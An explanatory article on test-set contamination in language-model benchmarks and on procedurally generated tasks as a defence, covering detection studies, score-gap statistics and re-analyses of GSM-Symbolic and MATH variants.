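# Procedural task generation as a defense against contamination in capability evaluations

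## Contamination, task generators and what a score gap can show

Procedural task generation is the use of a computer program to write new test problems and their answers each time someone runs a test. Evaluators usually test large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on benchmarks, which are fixed, published sets of problems. But these models are trained on very large collections of text, much of it from the public internet, where the benchmark problems also appear. Contamination occurs when test problems, their answers or close equivalents get into the training data, so that the score overstates how well the model does on problems it has not seen. Evaluators generate fresh problems to avoid this, and the method works against one kind of contamination.

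### How test problems get into training data

Test problems can enter a language model's training data at either of two broad stages. In pre-training, the model learns to continue text from an enormous collection. In post-training, its developers refine it on narrower material, such as questions paired with good answers. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, list four routes. A web crawler may copy the benchmark's own files. It may also copy blog posts, teaching materials and solution write-ups that repeat the problems. The question-and-answer sets used in post-training may contain benchmark-like items. Someone may also add the test deliberately to climb a leaderboard. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) adds a less direct possibility, distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs and may pick up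 material the other was trained on.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of bug-fixing tasks from open-source projects, is an example of contamination through web crawling, because many developers train on those same projects. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported that every leading model the company tested could reproduce, for some tasks, either the original human-written fix or details of the problem statement word for word. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* listed the models as GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview.

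Developers typically filter their training data by deleting text that shares a long run of words or characters with a test problem. This filter catches exact contamination, where the training set contains the test item itself (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination*). It is much less effective at catching reworded items.

### What an outsider can check

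A few developers publish their training data, so anyone can search it. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers had already filtered it for test problems. They found that at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, appeared verbatim in the model's reinforcement learning data. The developers have since fixed this. The researchers also found semantic duplicates, which are training examples worded differently from a test problem but solved by the same method. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates.

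In *How Much Is Left Matters*, Anand (2026) ran a simpler search on the published corpus of Olmo 3's predecessor, OLMo 2, looking for problems from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style mathematics problems. Anand took a 15-word passage from the middle of each problem that was long enough, and found a match in the corpus for 183 of 346 problems (52.9%). With 25-word passages, which hardly ever match by accident, 77 of 219 problems had a match.

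For most leading models, nobody outside the company can run such a search. Many developers keep their training data proprietary for privacy and commercial reasons. Some publish a description, such as Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, but a summary doesn't let outsiders check whether the data contain a particular test question. They can only question the model and infer its training from its behavior.

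That inference is unreliable in both directions. One common probe gives a model the start of a test problem and checks whether it reproduces the rest. Anand tried this on seven models with problems from a 2026 mathematics contest, which none of them could have seen. Given the first 80% of the text, the models still produced the exact ending in 6.2% of cases, because contest problems tend to end in stock phrases. Conversely, two models fine-tuned from bases known to recite MATH-500 showed almost no recall of it, so low recall doesn't rule out contamination in the base model.

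*Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) tested for contamination by comparing a model's next-word guesses with and without extra passages from the same dataset in its prompt. Extra passages tend to help with unfamiliar text and to disrupt the recall of memorized text. The test separated seen from unseen collections very well on open models with known training data (0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but not on five commercial models. The two Claude models mostly replied as an assistant would instead of continuing the passage. For the DeepSeek and Kimi models, text they had very probably seen scored about the same as text from 2026. Lau and colleagues conclude that evidence from outside the model cannot by itself prove that a developer trained on particular data.

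So an outsider can sometimes catch contamination but can't certify its absence.

### The November 2026 continuation test

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest recent case of detected contamination. Qin and colleagues tested four public base models, which have been pre-trained to continue text but not yet turned into assistants. Evaluators usually show a base model a few solved examples followed by a test question, and cut it off once it has answered. Qin and colleagues instead let the models run to their output limit. Some models went on to write other questions from the same test set, with answers, often in their original order. None of these items had appeared in the input.

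An item counted as leaked only if the model reproduced the complete question, all the answer options or accompanying text, and the reference answer. Differences in capitals and spacing did not matter, but a paraphrase did not count. For HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python programming problems, the model had to reproduce the benchmark's own solution, not just write a program that worked. Two of the models reproduced a typing error in the original, "examble". Qin and colleagues then recomputed each model's ordinary test score with every leaked item marked wrong. The table gives the results for HumanEval, MATH-500 and GSM8K, a set of 1,319 grade-school arithmetic word problems.

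| Base model | GSM8K leaked | GSM8K score, before → after | HumanEval leaked | HumanEval score, before → after | MATH-500 leaked | MATH-500 score, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.8% | 84.2 → 83.6 | 9.1% | 76.4 → 67.8 | 0% | 56.4 → 56.4 |
| Hy3-preview | 5.1% | 85.3 → 81.0 | 6.7% | 88.7 → 82.6 | 0% | 69.2 → 69.2 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 4.4% | 71.7 → 68.8 | 73.8% | 98.8 → 25.8 | 0% | 61.8 → 61.8 |
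| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 80.1% | 91.2 → 17.2 | 96.3% | 100 → 3.7 | 0% | 74.6 → 74.6 |

Across the study's 20 benchmarks, the average score of ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last among the four models. DeepSeek and Hy3 each lost less than 1.5 points, and part of that loss is doubtful evidence of contamination. About a third of it comes from WinoGrande, a benchmark of paired sentences that differ in one word, so a model that sees one sentence can write the other without having seen it before.

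The zeros for MATH-500 are weak evidence. The probe finds only what a model happens to recite, and Qin and colleagues say that finding nothing does not show the data is clean. If a match requires only the question, not the answer, ERNIE's figure rises to 2%. MATH-500 is also a subset of a larger published test set. A model reciting the larger set in order would mostly write problems that the probe doesn't count, which may partly explain the zeros.

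The adjusted scores are also only lower bounds, because marking a leaked problem wrong assumes that the model could not have solved it without the leak. ERNIE's adjusted score on GSM8K was 17.2, but only 19.9% of the problems were still eligible for credit. ERNIE solved about 86% of those, compared with about 92% of the leaked problems. On HumanEval, only six problems were still eligible, and ERNIE solved all of them. The 86% is not a clean measure of skill either, because some of the remaining problems may have leaked undetected, and they may be easier or harder than the rest. Still, the gap between 17 and 86 shows that an evaluator can learn little about a model's skill by subtracting credit for leaked problems, and needs to test it on problems it hasn't seen.

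### Generators, and what a model can learn from one

Suppose an evaluator writes this problem: "A printer turns out A pages a minute and runs for B minutes. Then it jams and spoils C of the pages. How many good pages are left?" The text with its three slots is a template. The generator is the program that fills the slots and works out the answer, A × B − C. It picks A between 5 and 20, B between 3 and 12, and C between 1 and 14. A number called the seed fixes these picks, so the same seed always gives the same problem. Seed 7 might give 12 pages a minute, 9 minutes and 13 spoiled pages, with the answer 95. Seed 8 might give 17, 4 and 6, with the answer 62. Each of these problems is an instance. The verifier is the program that checks a model's reply, here by comparing two whole numbers. A problem with many right answers needs a more complex verifier. If the task is to find a route through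 a maze, for example, the verifier must trace the route in the reply.

A model that trains on such problems could come away with any of three things:

- **The instance.** The printer problem with 12, 9 and 13 goes with 95.
- **The template's recipe.** Multiply the first two numbers and subtract the third.
- **The general skill.** The model can turn a described situation into arithmetic, and so can also handle a leaking tank, or a printer problem that states the number of good pages and asks for the minutes.

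A new seed protects only against memorized answers. Someone who has memorized "95" gets seed 8 wrong, but the recipe A × B − C works for every seed because the generator computes every answer that way. Drawing a thousand new instances instead of ten does not change this.

Template leakage occurs when exposure to a template or generator in training raises a model's scores on new instances without a matching gain on related tasks. Spiesberger and colleagues trained a model on half of MuSR, a benchmark of generated mystery-style stories. Its accuracy rose as much on the unused half as on the half used for training, but stayed flat on a related benchmark. Developers can also deliberately train a model on a generator's tasks through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, rewarding the model whenever the verifier accepts its answer.

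Even the protection against memorized instances depends on how many different instances the generator can produce. The printer template has 16 × 10 × 14 = 2,240 instances. A developer who ran it 5,000 times with random seeds would have collected about 89% of them, so most of the problems an evaluator then generated would already be in that collection.

### Reading the gap

To use a generator against contamination, evaluators usually score the model on both published and newly generated problems. The public-fresh gap is the first score minus the second. A positive gap and a zero gap each have more than one possible explanation.

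| Result | Possible cause | What would help to tell |
|---|---|---|
| Public score higher | The model memorized public instances | A comparable model without the exposure shows a smaller gap |
| Public score higher | The fresh instances are harder | Models without the exposure, or people, lose about as much |
| Public score higher | Chance | The gap shrinks toward zero as the number of problems grows |
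| No gap | The model has the general skill | The score holds up on related tasks from other sources |
| No gap | Template leakage | The score drops on those related tasks |
| No gap | The model fails on both sets | Both scores sit near the level of guessing |

A little algebra shows how these causes mix. Let m be the share of public problems that the model answers correctly from memory, and s the rate at which it would solve public problems without any memory of them. Let d be the number of points by which the fresh problems are harder. If the memorized problems are otherwise typical, the public score is m + (1 − m)s and the fresh score is s − d. Subtracting gives

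gap = m(1 − s) + d,

plus sampling noise.

The gap therefore measures how much memorization raised a model's score, not how much the model memorized, and memorization raises a strong model's score only a little. If 40% of the public test is memorized and the two sets are equally difficult, a model that would otherwise solve half the problems shows a gap of 20 points, and one that would solve 95% shows a gap of 2. ERNIE recited 80% of GSM8K. If the 86% it scored on the remainder is roughly what it would score without memorization, perfect recall of that 80% would open a gap of only about 11 points. Template leakage also narrows the gap that memorized instances would otherwise produce, because it raises s on both sets. If the fresh problems happen to be easier than the public ones, d is negative and can hide memorization altogether.

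With 200 public and 100 fresh problems and scores around 75%, a gap of up to 10 points is within the ordinary range of chance, which is more than people tend to expect. A generator can supply more problems with almost no extra work, but instances of one template are too similar to each count as an independent problem. For this reason, GSM-Symbolic, a templated version of GSM8K, compares whole sets of instances.

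### A controlled case: CoEval

The best way to avoid misreading a gap is to test a second model that has not memorized the public test. If the fresh problems are harder, the second model should also lose points on them, and subtracting its gap from the first model's removes the drop they share.

In *CoEval*, Apartsin and Aperstein (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small open model, until it had memorized 200 public questions from SciQ, a set of science questions. They then tested it on those 200 questions and on 100 fresh questions of the same kind. For comparison, they also tested the model from before fine-tuning and GPT-4o-mini, a much stronger commercial model.

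| Model | 200 memorized questions | 100 fresh questions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen after memorizing | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| Qwen before | 0.625 | 0.53 | 0.095 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.845 | 0.81 | 0.035 |

The tiny model beats GPT-4o-mini on the public questions but loses to it on the fresh ones, which supports the case for fresh problems. To estimate how much of the 0.26 gap comes from memorization, Apartsin and Aperstein subtract the 0.095 gap that Qwen had before fine-tuning, which leaves about 0.16. They attribute the remaining 0.095 to something other than memorization, such as harder fresh questions.

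If they had used GPT-4o-mini as the clean model, they would have gotten 0.26 − 0.035, or about 0.22. The two results differ because each control gives a different estimate of d, the extra difficulty of the fresh questions. Subtracting gaps works only if harder questions lower both models' scores by the same number of points, and there is no strong reason to expect that when one model is weak and the other is strong.

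GPT-4o-mini differs from the fine-tuned Qwen in size, developer and all of its training, so its gap may be small for reasons unrelated to clean data. Qwen without the fine-tuning is a closer match, but it also differs in more than contamination. Fine-tuning raised the score on the fresh questions from 0.53 to 0.74, so the model learned something beyond the 200 answers. It might have learned the expected form of an answer, the habits of SciQ's question writers or some actual science, and the experiment can't distinguish between these. A model that scores 0.74 may well lose fewer points on harder questions than one that scores 0.53.

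Both "clean" controls may also have seen some of the test, since Apartsin and Aperstein count SciQ among the datasets that current models have in their pre-training data. The samples are also small. If every answer is treated as independent, which is a rough assumption, the 95% interval around the 0.16 runs from about 0.02 to 0.31, and Qwen's original gap of 0.095 is compatible with no gap. The experiment shows convincingly that memorization can reverse a ranking, but it gives a poor estimate of how many points memorization adds.

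A tighter design gives both models the same amount of training and varies only which facts they see. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) built 2,048 groups of small database and Python tasks in which the right choice among four depended on a private fact that could not be worked out from the task. Singh then trained adapters, small sets of extra weights attached to a model, in pairs. One adapter saw the facts for half the tasks and its partner saw the facts for the other half, so each task had one model that had seen its answer and a near-twin that had not. Without exposure, the models scored about 25%, the rate of guessing. Exposure added between 3.22 and 10.66 points, depending on the model and the kind of task.

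Exposure still raised scores by 3.21 to 10.31 points when Singh paraphrased the tasks, and by 2.80 to 5.60 points when he changed the layout of the databases or the programming interface. Rewording a leaked problem therefore doesn't make it fresh, and a generator has to change the answer too. Singh trained each adapter only once, so the figures don't capture variation between training runs. Each private fact was also unrelated to the others, so the model had no general method to learn. The design therefore isolates memorized instances and can't measure template leakage. Measuring that requires training on part of a template's output and testing on the rest, with a related task from outside the template as a check.

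## GSM-Symbolic: school mathematics with changed names and numbers

GSM8K is the set of grade-school word problems that ERNIE could largely recite. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), most of them from Apple, turned 100 of these problems into templates and tested 25 models on new versions. Most models scored lower on the new versions. The team took this as a sign that language models copy reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning. Critics replied that most of the drops were too small to distinguish from chance, and that the new questions contained larger numbers. In 2026, one re-examination repeated the comparison of old and new questions, and another repeated a test that added irrelevant clauses to the questions.

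### Filling a template

Mirzadeh and colleagues picked the 100 questions at random from GSM8K's test set. In each one they marked the names and numbers that could change, gave every number a range, and wrote conditions to keep the problem sensible, such as requiring a division to give a whole number. They used a program to confirm that the original numbers met the conditions and led to the original answer. People then read ten random instances of each template and later rechecked any question that fewer than two models had solved. Each template produced 50 instances, for a total of 5,000 questions, divided into 50 sets that each contain one new version of every original question.

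In one template, a woman gets out toys for her nephew. She has x building blocks, y stuffed animals and z stacking rings. She then buys a tube of bouncy balls, which brings the total to T. The question is how many balls were in the tube, and the answer is T − (x + y + z).

| | Blocks | Stuffed animals | Rings | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K original | 31 | 8 | 9 | 62 | 14 |
| One new instance | 71 | 47 | 30 | 238 | 90 |

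*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) gives the new instance, in which the woman's name is Valeria, along with a wrong answer from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, a small open model. The model found the right numbers to combine, but it added the three numbers and got 158 instead of 148. It then subtracted the total given in the problem from that sum instead of the other way round, arrived at −80, and replied that the problem must contain an error.

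The new numbers are much larger than the old ones because the template requires them to be. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2024) compares the template's ranges with the original values. The total must lie between 100 and 500 and the answer between 85 and 200, so the template can't produce the original question, and every answer it produces is larger than the original total.

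### The 2024 results

Each prompt contained eight solved examples, then a question with an instruction to think step by step. Nearly all the models always output their most likely next word, so differences between versions of a question came from the names and numbers, not random sampling. Scores on the best and worst of the 50 sets still differed by more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B, a small Google model, and by about 15 points for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. Mirzadeh and colleagues report that for 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions fell on the high side of the 50 new scores. They suggest contamination as one explanation.

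GSM-Symbolic also changed names and numbers separately. Scores stayed close to those on the original questions when only the names changed. They fell and varied more when only the numbers changed, and for almost all models they fell further when both changed. Memorization would produce this pattern, because a question with new names keeps its old answer. A model that makes more mistakes with larger numbers would also show it.

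Mirzadeh and colleagues varied the difficulty by removing or adding clauses. One question asks for the price of a 60-minute phone call that costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that. The answer is $31. Removing the price change makes the answer $36. Adding a further drop to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes makes it $24, and also adding a 25% discount on bills above $10 makes it $18. In another variant, GSM-NoOp, they added a clause that sounds relevant but does not affect the answer. The table shows average scores for six of the 25 models.

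| Model | Original 100 | New names and numbers | One clause fewer | One clause more | Two clauses more | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 53.0 | 23.3 | 8.9 | 11.2 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 42.0 | 30.5 | 44.9 | 13.1 | 4.0 | 10.1 |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 85.9 | 63.4 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-27B-it | 92.0 | 88.3 | 90.2 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 94.4 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
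| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 93.6 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

The two strongest models lost little or no accuracy when names and numbers changed, and o1-preview also handled the extra clauses well. The small models' accuracy fell steeply as clauses were added, and every model lost points when the irrelevant clause was included. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models' reasoning is fragile and may be closer to "sophisticated pattern matching" than to logical reasoning. They define logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a goal that is new to the reasoner, which excludes repeating steps seen in training.

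The steep fall with added clauses is weaker evidence for this than it looks, since harder questions lower anyone's score. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024) point out in their ICLR Blogposts critique that small errors compound. If a model gets each arithmetic step right with the same probability, its chance of a correct answer shrinks by a constant factor with every added step, even if it always picks the right steps. Phi-3-mini's score didn't shrink by a constant factor, though. On each harder version, it was 94%, then 79%, then 59% of the score on the version before. Mirzadeh and colleagues also checked the calculations that Gemma2-9B-it wrote out, and 97.1% were correct even on the hardest version. At that rate, six steps in a row would all be correct about 84% of the time, yet the model solved only 41.8% of the questions, so arithmetic errors alone don't explain the fall. The fall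 doesn't show that the model was matching patterns either, because an added clause may bring more than one extra step, or a harder kind of step.

### Was the drop larger than chance?

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested whether the 50 new scores differed from the original score, and for most models they did. But their test treated the original score as exact, although it comes from only 100 questions and can easily be several points off by chance.

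Ivanova and colleagues used a test that allows for this uncertainty. Of the 25 models, three did significantly worse on the new questions (Gemma-7b, Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 and Phi-2) and one did significantly better (Llama3-8b). When they pooled seven models from different families, the overall drop was borderline: p was 0.047 with the largest model of each family and 0.078 with the smallest. (The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed, and researchers usually call a result significant below 0.05.)

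Even that count of four is doubtful, because the 2024 table seems to contain copied rows. In five cases, a base model and its instruction-tuned version have the same average and spread on GSM-Symbolic to the last printed digit. Gemma-7b and Llama3-8b belong to such pairs. When Długosz and colleagues ran these two models again, Gemma-7b's loss shrank from 24.4 points to 0.3, and Llama3-8b's gain of 13.6 points became a loss of 7.6. They suspect that the models' files had changed since 2024, but copied rows would explain these two cases more simply.

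### Why 5,000 questions count as about 164

Instances of one template are not independent, so the 5,000 new questions provide less information than 5,000 independent questions would. A model that can work out how many bouncy balls Valeria has can probably do so with other numbers too, while one that mistakes the 238 toys for the number of balls will probably get all 50 versions wrong. An evaluator can therefore learn most of what a template can reveal from a few instances.

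Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect. If each template has k instances, and ρ is the correlation between a model's results on two instances of the same template, then

design effect = 1 + (k − 1)ρ.

Dividing the number of questions by the design effect gives the number of independent questions that would be equally informative. For example, if the correlation is 0.6 and each template has 50 instances, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.6 = 30.4, so 5,000 questions are as informative as about 164 independent ones. At an accuracy of 80%, the 95% margin of error is then about 6 points. Treating all 5,000 questions as independent would understate it as 1 point.

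Generating more instances per template barely helps. With 10 per template, 1,000 questions would count as 156 independent questions, and raising that to 1,000 per template, or 100,000 questions, would increase the count only to 167. For a more precise estimate, an evaluator has to write more templates.

The assumed 0.6 is on the high side but realistic. If a model found all templates equally hard, its scores on sets of 100 questions would have a variance of p(1 − p)/100, where p is its average accuracy. The actual variance s² is smaller, because every set contains the same easy and hard templates. The shortfall gives an estimate of the correlation:

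ρ ≈ 1 − 100s² / (p(1 − p)).

This formula gives values from 0.23 to 0.66 when applied to the averages and spreads that Długosz and colleagues published for 20 models. About half of the values are above 0.5.

Clustering adds less error when an evaluator compares old and new versions of the same templates, since a template that is hard in one version is usually hard in the other. But each template has only one original question, so generating more instances does not average out the chance variation in the original score. With 100 templates, an accuracy of 80% and a correlation of 0.6 between questions from the same template, the gap between the old and new scores has a standard error of about √(0.4 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 2.5 points. Chance alone can therefore move the gap by 5 points in either direction, which is about the size of most of the drops reported in 2024.

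### The 2026 re-evaluation

Długosz and colleagues reran 20 of the 25 models on the original questions and the 5,000 new ones. They left out OpenAI's four models, whose weights are not available to download, and one Microsoft model that they couldn't get to work.

They analyzed the answers with a mixed-effects model, a statistical model that separates the effect of interest from differences between groups of related observations. Here the effect of interest is being a new question instead of an original, and the groups are the templates. For each language model, with P as the probability of a correct answer to a version of template t,

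log(P / (1 − P)) = a + b × New + u_t.

"New" is 0 for an original question and 1 for a generated one. The term u_t raises or lowers the odds for every version of template t, so 50 versions of one easy question don't count as 50 separate successes. The coefficient b measures how much a model's performance drops on new questions from the same template. To see how much b could vary by chance, Długosz and colleagues refitted the statistical model 2,000 times, each time on 100 templates drawn at random with repeats allowed.

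Eight of the 20 models showed a significant change, in every case a drop. The table's last column gives the p-value after correcting for larger numbers.

| Model | Originals | New questions | Change | p | p, corrected for number size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60.0 | 39.7 | −20.3 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 36.0 | 27.5 | −8.5 | 0.025 | 0.207 |
| Gemma-7b-it | 31.0 | 22.8 | −8.2 | 0.043 | 0.133 |
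| Gemma-2-9b | 69.0 | 61.1 | −7.9 | 0.024 | 0.013 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 87.0 | 79.4 | −7.6 | 0.013 | 0.239 |
| Llama-3-8B | 55.0 | 47.4 | −7.6 | 0.026 | 0.013 |
| Gemma-2b | 19.0 | 12.0 | −7.0 | 0.030 | 0.081 |
| Mathstral-7B | 82.0 | 75.1 | −6.9 | 0.042 | 0.046 |

The count of eight depends on the method. Fitting the statistical model only once, without redrawing templates, had flagged ten language models. Testing 20 language models at the 5% level should produce about one false alarm even if none of them has really changed. After a standard adjustment for this, only Phi-2's drop remained significant.

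The other 12 models showed no significant drop, but their accuracy may still have fallen. The smallest drop that reached significance was 6.9 points, and a test with 100 original questions would usually miss a real drop of 3 or 4 points.

In a revision of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results are not statistically significant under the assumptions of their critics, Ivanova and colleagues, but they reject those assumptions. They argue that a student who knows grade-school but not high-school mathematics will score 50% every time on a test with ten questions of each kind, which doesn't mean that the student has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly. Similarly, they argue, a model that truly understood a question should solve it whatever names it uses.

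The re-evaluation provides a rough check of this picture. Gemma-2-27b-it, the largest model that Długosz and colleagues tested, got all 51 versions right or all 51 wrong on 56 of the 100 templates. Gemma-7b did so on only 10. This is a strict standard, since a single slip in 51 breaks it, but these models plainly did not solve templates on an all-or-nothing basis. The student argument also favors the mixed-effects model over a simple coin-flip model, because the term u_t represents questions that are easy or hard for a language model in every version.

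### Larger numbers

The generated questions contain larger numbers than the originals across the whole set, not just in the toy problem. Długosz and colleagues compared the distributions of all whole numbers written in digits in the two sets. The share of numbers at or below a given size differs by as much as 12 percentage points, far more than chance would explain. Mirzadeh and colleagues had written that the range "does not increase significantly". They knew that the new questions had more three-digit answers, but judged that current models could handle them.

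To measure the effect, Długosz and colleagues gave each question a score γ, the sum of the base-10 logarithms of its whole numbers. An extra digit on one number adds about 1. For the toy problem,

original: log 31 + log 8 + log 9 + log 62 ≈ 5.1

new instance: log 71 + log 47 + log 30 + log 238 ≈ 7.4.

They then added γ to the mixed-effects model. For Phi-3.5-mini, each extra unit of γ multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 0.74, so the 2.2 extra units in Valeria's question would roughly halve them. If the model solved the original version 87% of the time, it would solve hers about 77% of the time, even if memorization played no part.

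With γ in the model, four of the eight drops were no longer statistically significant. This doesn't show that larger numbers fully explain those four. For Phi-3.5-mini, the estimated effect of a question being new shrank by about half. For Gemma-2b, it shrank by less than a fifth, enough to raise p from 0.030 to 0.081. For Gemma-2-9b and Llama-3-8B, it grew slightly. The measure is also crude because it ignores fractions and decimals and, as a sum, rises with the count of numbers in a question as well as their size.

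Ivanova and colleagues had also estimated the effect of number size by giving two models plain addition problems. From the error rates, they calculated how often each model would get all three calculations in the toy problem right. Phi-3.5-mini would succeed 82.1% of the time with Apple's ranges and 86.6% with ranges closer to the original. For Llama3-8b-instruct, the difference was only 0.8 points. This is a single template, and its shift in numbers may be unusually large, but the result suggests that the same change can lower one model's accuracy by several points and barely affect another's.

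Długosz and colleagues got more direct evidence by having a computer do the arithmetic. They asked the eight models to write a short Python program for each question, then ran the programs. Phi-2, which had previously scored 20 points lower on the new questions than on the originals, now scored 63.0% on the originals and 66.6% on the new ones. So it could set up the new problems about as well as the old ones, and much of its earlier difficulty was with the calculations. With a second version of the program prompt, none of the eight models had a significant drop.

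Some of this improvement would have happened anyway. The eight models were selected because their first results were significant, and results selected that way tend to shrink when the test is repeated under new conditions. The prompts also changed more than the arithmetic. Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral no longer dropped significantly once the worked examples were reworded, even without a program. Długosz and colleagues found no explanation for these two models' original drops other than patterns learned from training data, though they can't rule out sensitivity to formatting.

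### Irrelevant clauses

The largest drops in accuracy in 2024 came from GSM-NoOp, which adds an irrelevant clause to each question. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. GPT-4o fell from 94.9% to 63.1%, and Phi-3-mini from 80.7% to 18.0%. Showing a model eight solved versions of the same question without the extra clause generally did not help. Ivanova and colleagues found a significant drop for all 25 models, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

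But subtracting the five kiwis might be a sensible reading of the question. Word problems rarely include a detail that doesn't matter, so mentioning the small kiwis could imply that they shouldn't count. A 2026 replication tried to distinguish this kind of misunderstanding from a failure to reason. Apple had released the GSM-Symbolic questions but not GSM-NoOp, so the replicators had to make their own version. They took 1,000 GSM-Symbolic questions, ten per template, and had Claude Opus 4.6 add an irrelevant clause to each, using the three examples in the 2024 paper as a guide. They discarded malformed results, which left 945 questions.

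Two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then classified every clause as truly irrelevant, ambiguous or actually relevant. The replicators kept only the 117 questions (12.4%) whose clause GPT-5.5 classified as truly irrelevant. One such clause, in a question about a smaller order, mentioned a discount for buying at least 50 items. Another said that some of the boys in a group were siblings of some of the girls. The rejected clauses included an item's sale price last month and the weight of the same bags last season.

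The replicators tested GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. On the unaudited questions, the drops were almost the same as in the original study. On the 117 audited questions, the drops were between 0 and 2 points, and none was distinguishable from zero. With only 117 questions, the replicators could not rule out a drop of a few points, but they would have detected a 30-point drop, which would have meant about 35 more wrong answers.

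The audit is the weak point. The two auditors often disagreed. GPT-5.5 kept 12% of the clauses and Claude Opus 4.6 kept 36%, and their agreement was only 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The audit may also be circular. A language model may call a clause ambiguous because language models tend to be misled by it, and the audit would then remove exactly the questions that reveal the weakness. For example, a careful reader who is asked for today's cost would ignore last month's sale price, but o1-preview failed on a very similar question in 2024. The question gave the current cost of some school supplies and said that prices were 10% lower last year. The model took 10% off and answered $261.90 instead of $291.

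The more lenient audit partly addresses this worry, because the drops were still indistinguishable from zero on the roughly 340 clauses that Claude Opus 4.6 accepted. But nearly all the errors must be in the remaining questions, which make up almost two thirds of the total. Whether those errors are failures of reasoning depends on how a reasonable person would read the clauses, and neither Mirzadeh and colleagues nor the replicators report giving the questions to people.

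### What each side can still claim

Mirzadeh and colleagues can still claim that small open models from 2024 tended to do worse on the new questions. In the re-evaluation, 19 of the 20 models lost points, and the average drop across all 20 was 5.3 points. These drops are weaker evidence than 19 independent results would be, because every model answered the same 100 original questions. If those were easier than a typical instance of their templates, all the models would lose points together, and the larger numbers in the new questions make that likely. Mirzadeh and colleagues can also claim that their irrelevant clauses misled every model they tested. Neither result shows that language models in general don't reason.

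Critics of GSM-Symbolic can claim that only Phi-2's drop in accuracy holds up after correcting for the number of models tested, that larger numbers in the problems explain part of this drop and of several others, and that stronger models ignored clauses that were clearly irrelevant. They have not shown that the smaller drops were zero or that contamination played no part in them.

GSM-Symbolic does little to settle the question of contamination. No one compared a model trained on GSM8K with a similar model that was not, so the score gaps between original and altered questions mix the effects of memorization, harder arithmetic and chance. A better version would use number ranges centered on the original values and turn all 1,319 GSM8K test questions into templates. The additional templates would cut the chance variation in the gap from about 5 points to about 1.4. The templates would also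 need to be new, because Apple published the existing ones in 2024 and a newer model could score well on them by having trained on them.

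## The MATH benchmark: altered problems, cut-off problems and random arithmetic

MATH consists of problems from American high-school mathematics competitions. Its test set has 5,000 problems, graded from level 1 to level 5, and MATH-500 is a subset of them. Many of the problems require a particular trick, so a model can memorize the method as well as the answer. Researchers have tested for both kinds of memorization by altering the problems. They have also given models the first part of a problem to see whether they could recite the rest, and used random arithmetic as an uncontaminated comparison.

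### Problems rewritten as code

*Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap* (Srivastava, M B and colleagues, 2024) turns MATH problems into templates. Each template has three short functions: one picks the inputs from a seed, one writes the question and one works out the answer. Running all the functions with one seed produces a new copy of the test, called a snapshot. The researchers released snapshots for October, November and December 2023 but kept the code private, which makes it harder for developers to train on the templates. They converted 2,060 of the 5,000 problems, including every problem that any of their tested models had solved in its original form.

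One original problem is to find the probability that the two E's in SIXTEEN are not side by side after the letters are shuffled. In a word of n letters, they are side by side with probability 2/n, so the answer is (n − 2)/n, or 5/7 for SIXTEEN. The generator replaces SIXTEEN with a random string of 6 to 16 letters that contains EE. GPT-4 solved the original but only one of three new versions.

The generator can produce an enormous number of strings, but the answer depends only on their length, so there are only 11 possible answers. A model that has learned the method only needs to count letters. Counting may also make the new versions harder, because language models read text in chunks of several letters, and the letters in a nonsense string are harder to count than those in a familiar word.

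### How scoring every version widens the gap

Srivastava and colleagues credited a model with a problem only if it solved the original and all three new versions. They called the share of problems that passed the functional accuracy, and defined

reasoning gap = (original accuracy − functional accuracy) / original accuracy.

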